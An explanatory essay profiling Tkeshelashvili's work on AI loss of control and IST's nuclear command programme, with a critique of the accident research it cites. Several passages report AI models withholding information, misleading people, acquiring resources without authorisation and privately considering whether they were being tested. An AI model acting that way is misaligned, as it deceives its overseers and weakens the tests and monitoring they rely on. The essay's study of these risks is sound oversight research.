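In her February 2026 interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili said that loss of control in 2026 is a "gradual erosion of human oversight" that has already begun, not robots taking over. In her view, a model might withhold information, later mislead people and eventually act against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time. She said that some of this behaviour was appearing in production systems and that people often dismissed it as "glitches". She worries most that people could lose control so slowly that they notice too late, so she prefers systematic monitoring to a rushed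 intervention during a crisis.

The working group also thought that loss of control may emerge gradually, but the report acknowledges that it could happen suddenly. It cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who has described both a slow decline and an abrupt breakdown from which people could not recover. Another difficulty is that some apparent glitches are ordinary faults rather than signs of lost control. The report does not discuss false alarms, although a monitoring system that produces too many would soon lose policymakers' attention.

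In *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, Tkeshelashvili (2026) responded to two essays circulating on LinkedIn. Matt Shumer's "Something Big is Happening" presented AI as a turning point for civilisation, and a reply urged readers not to panic. She found some truth in both but thought they almost entirely ignored the evidence of worrying behaviour in AI systems. She argued that people can welcome mystery as a source of discovery and still investigate risks that are becoming visible. She considered it responsible, not pessimistic, to monitor behaviour that nobody can fully explain. She wanted the same foresight applied to the benefits of AI, for example in medicine.

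She also advised readers to ask who is behind any claim about AI, including her own, and what the author's institution and incentives are. Her work involves organizations whose interests do not all align: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the loss-of-control report, the Future of Life Institute supports her survey project, and the working group includes leading AI companies.

Tkeshelashvili asks the bankers, doctors, professors and others she meets how they personally use AI, because she believes people rely less on talking points when they speak outside their official roles. She calls their answers more nuanced than viral content, but gives no examples.

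### Work since February 2026

The loss-of-control report promised further monitoring and publications on practical ways to reduce the risk. The monitoring began on 29 April 2026 with a post about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because it could find and exploit software flaws. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should think less about what an attacker could ask the model to do and more about what it might do by itself when it has a difficult goal and weak constraints.

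They matched Anthropic's published findings to five of the seven indicators, including unauthorised resource acquisition, for which the February report had no labelled case. They acknowledged that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved. They did not give the model a warning level.

Anthropic had compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would by leading harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili reject the comparison because clients choose to follow a guide. They see people as more like passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine and, to some extent, the aircraft itself.

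The post also comes closest to the promised work on reducing the risk. Verma and Tkeshelashvili still want tests before release, but they think control should depend mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident procedures and repeated authorisation. One reason is that Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour only during internal use after a 24-hour review. Another is that in about 29 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. If a model can recognise a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

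These are sensible priorities, but the post does not say who would grant the repeated authorisation or what would lead them to withdraw it. No fuller report on mitigation seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Tkeshelashvili does not seem to have discussed loss of control in any press interviews.

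## Her connection to IST's nuclear work

Tkeshelashvili does not appear to have worked on the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. IST has a long-running programme on the subject, but other people lead it and write its reports. She does not seem to have written or spoken publicly about NC3.

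IST's web page for the programme, *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, listed five experts in April 2026: Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive; Sylvia Mishra, its director of nuclear policy; Brandon Cortino and Catherine Murphy from the nuclear policy staff; and Rebecca Hersman, a senior fellow.

She may still have helped informally, for example by commenting on a draft. Her staff biography says she contributes to the Institute for Security and Technology's broader work on AI, cybersecurity, national security and the geopolitics of technology. That description could cover nuclear weapons, but the biography does not mention them. Even if she did help, the views in the nuclear reports would still be their authors' own.

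IST held a workshop on AI and nuclear command, control, and communications in April 2025, the same month as Tkeshelashvili's first tabletop exercise. But the exercise was about a loss of control at an AI lab, and her published account of it does not mention nuclear command.

### What NC3 does

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025) notes that people often call NC3 the "fourth leg" of the US nuclear enterprise. The other three are land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, which are of little use to a government that cannot recognise an attack or send orders to its forces.

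Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, concentrated on three functions:

- **Strategic warning** uses satellites, radar and other intelligence to detect an attack or the preparations for one.
- **Decision support** gives leaders an assessment of the situation and of their options.
- **Adaptive targeting** allows planners to change targets and plans as a crisis or war develops.

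In strategic warning, an AI model might mistake harmless data for a missile launch. In decision support, it might leave out an option or make a doubtful assessment look certain, and a leader with only minutes to decide could hardly check its output. A person can therefore have the final say and still depend heavily on AI, so a rule that only a human may order a launch does not settle how much AI a state can safely use in the rest of the system.

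### IST's nuclear programme

IST's work on NC3 goes back to January 2019, when it hosted a discussion on NC3 modernisation around the world. Its partners were the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability and Stanford University's Preventive Defense Project.

Alexa Wehsener, Andrew Reddie, Leah Walker and Reiner then wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's 2023 report *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, which the US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored. They studied how AI in NC3 could affect strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear states have little reason to strike first or escalate a crisis. They also proposed confidence-building measures, steps that states take to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding. According to the institute, the proposals included limits on AI in weapon systems, norms for its use, more lines of communication, and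 closer cooperation between governments and industry.

The April 2025 workshop in Washington brought together people from the armed forces, government, industry, universities and civil society. Its central question was how new kinds of AI in NC3 would change strategic stability and deterrence over the next five years. IST staff wrote two background papers for the workshop and published them afterwards. The first was the July 2025 primer on the three functions, by Alice Saltini, Mishra and Reiner.

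The second was by Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They wanted to establish what counts as "novel" AI in this field, since nuclear forces have used automation and older forms of AI for decades. They expect the use of machine learning in NC3 to grow because it can assess huge amounts of intelligence quickly.

IST's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) sets out three main lessons from the workshop. The first is that a lack of human control, transparency and shared definitions makes miscalculation and unintended escalation more likely. The second is that soldiers, officials and engineers need war games designed for AI in NC3 to see how decision-support tools perform under pressure. The third is that no existing framework credibly deals with the certification and verification of AI in military systems, let alone in NC3.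 These are conclusions from an expert discussion, not test results, and the call for war games partly reflects the lack of such results.

The second phase began in December 2025 with funding from Longview Philanthropy, which also supported the earlier work. Mishra leads it. IST planned an executive committee and four working groups on competition in AI, the perspectives of different countries, technical development, and norms and governance. Their recommendations are meant for the US Department of Defense, the governments of nuclear-armed states and private AI developers, among others. Reiner said at the launch that AI was advancing faster than the Pentagon could buy it and that governance and testing had not kept up.

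IST staff continued the work in 2026:

- In July, IST brought the first participants in its Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator to the San Francisco Bay Area for five days. Mishra, in *On the Ground in Silicon Valley*, described how the team designed the programme. Sahil V. Shah, a senior fellow, leads the accelerator and Carnegie Corporation of New York supports it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort*.
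- That summer, the nuclear policy team discussed its emerging findings at a symposium of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. Cortino (2026), in *IST at STRATCOM*, wrote about the trip.
- In September, Reiner discussed how AI could change nuclear command in all nine nuclear-armed states on a podcast episode, Reiner and Panda's *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics* (2026).

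### Shared colleagues

Tkeshelashvili's closest connection to the nuclear programme is through two colleagues. Reiner co-wrote the 2023 report and both primers, and belongs to her AI Risk Reduction team. She and Saade thanked him for strategic guidance on the first compliance report.

The other is Steven Kelly, her co-author on the loss-of-control report. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put him in charge of its new Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability. The center builds on the NC3 programme, whose working groups by then included a former head of US Strategic Command and a former deputy secretary general of NATO. It also builds on IST's contacts with Chinese experts about the risks of advanced AI, a subject closer to Tkeshelashvili's own work. The announcement lists the loss-of-control framework and the survey of national security practitioners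 as part of IST's other work on AI.

Kelly now oversees nuclear work and has written with Tkeshelashvili about loss of control. That could make a joint project easier, but IST does not seem to have announced one.

### Nuclear sources in her reports

Her own reports touch on the nuclear field mainly through research on accidents. In Part 1 of *Navigating AI Compliance* (2024), Tkeshelashvili and Saade use Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, two accidents at civilian power stations, as cases. Nuclear weapons come up only in a short passage on earlier studies of failure. One study cited there, by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and J. E. Neu, is directly about NC3. It is a 1985 model of the reliability of US nuclear forces' warning and command systems.

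The same passage cites three IST publications. In 2023, Walker and Wehsener studied how communication systems between governments could fail in a nuclear crisis. Walker wrote separately about why accidents in complex systems matter for security. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wrote a 2020 paper for IST on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war. Tkeshelashvili and Saade do not discuss the findings of these works or give an opinion of them.

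The passage also cites two classic books on accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. This happens when a system is both complex and "tightly coupled". Complexity lets small faults affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that one step leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to stop the trouble from spreading. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared this theory with a more optimistic one, which holds that organisations can manage dangerous technology safely through backups, training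 and learning from mistakes. No US nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to support the optimists, but Sagan found a series of near misses. In 1979, for example, data that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live US warning system. He concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because organisations have reasons to play down their mistakes and so learn less from them.

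Perrow and Sagan are awkward sources for a report on compliance. Tkeshelashvili and Saade cite them in a sentence about research on "conventional engineering approaches to safety" and the reliability of nuclear arsenals, but don't mention that Perrow thought those approaches fail in some systems. They then recommend proactive risk management, which is closer to the optimistic theory that Sagan found less convincing. If Perrow is right, some of the 39 strategies in Part 2 could make an AI system harder to understand. Others would still make sense to him, such as a plan for when to shut a system down, which gives people a way to interrupt a chain of failures.

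The loss-of-control report makes a more ambitious argument from accidents and relies on Leveson instead. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that complex systems often behave in ways their designers did not expect. In their view, accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices share a pattern in which operators could not intervene in time, even though the systems had been extensively tested. They conclude that loss of control is already a familiar engineering problem rather than speculation.

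Leveson's work suits their purpose better than Perrow's because their report proposes monitoring and early intervention, which depend on accidents being preventable. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the 2012 book they cite, Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that accidents happen when designers, managers and regulators fail to keep a system within safe limits, and that better engineering can prevent many of them.

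Weapons play a small part in the report. The authors list NC3 among the subjects IST has explored, citing Mishra and Reiner, but don't discuss it further. They also mention DEFCON, the US scale of military readiness, as one model for their warning levels.

### How far past accidents support the case about AI

Past accidents are good evidence that people can lose control of a complex machine even after careful testing. Perrow's theory is more useful here than the eleven compliance cases because it specifies which features of a system make such accidents likely. An analyst can look for those features in AI without assuming that an AI company resembles Lehman Brothers or Boeing.

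An AI agent that can change a live database, call other software and act before anyone reviews its work is both complex and tightly coupled. A chatbot that drafts a letter for someone to read and correct is also complex inside, but the person has time to catch a mistake. Perrow's argument therefore supports concern about particular deployments more than about AI in general. It also suggests reducing the risk by slowing the process down and limiting what the system can reach, neither of which requires understanding the model.

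The loss-of-control report claims more than this evidence supports, partly because the accidents do not all fit the pattern it describes. At Three Mile Island, the operators did intervene, but they misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. For AI, that would be an argument for better information about what a system is doing, as well as for faster ways to stop it.

A more serious gap is that the authors worry most about AI systems that scheme or deceive, whereas a reactor does not conceal its condition to avoid being shut down. Past accidents can show that operators may fail to notice or correct a fault, which bears on indicators such as gradual drift, but they cannot show that an AI system will scheme or deceive. Evidence for that has to come from the experiments and incidents with AI that the report describes separately. The authors also define AI loss of control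 as "a hypothetical state", which fits poorly with their statement that loss of control is an established problem, unless they use the term more broadly in the second statement.

The accidents also don't show how likely a disaster is. Commercial aviation is one of the report's examples, yet flying has become far safer over the decades, helped by independent investigations and strict certification. This supports the oversight that Tkeshelashvili recommends, but it also means that loss of control need not become more common as a complex technology advances. Sagan's near misses may show either that luck prevented a catastrophe or that the safeguards worked often enough.

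The framework in her loss-of-control report would be difficult to apply to NC3. It covers only general-purpose AI, while nuclear forces also use older and more specialised systems. Its warning levels rise as evidence of incidents accumulates, but governments keep most information about NC3 secret, and a single failure there could be catastrophic. The framework also does not address the danger that a warning system can itself cause a crisis, as the false alarm of 1979 suggests. Tkeshelashvili does not seem to have written about whether her warning levels could apply to nuclear command.
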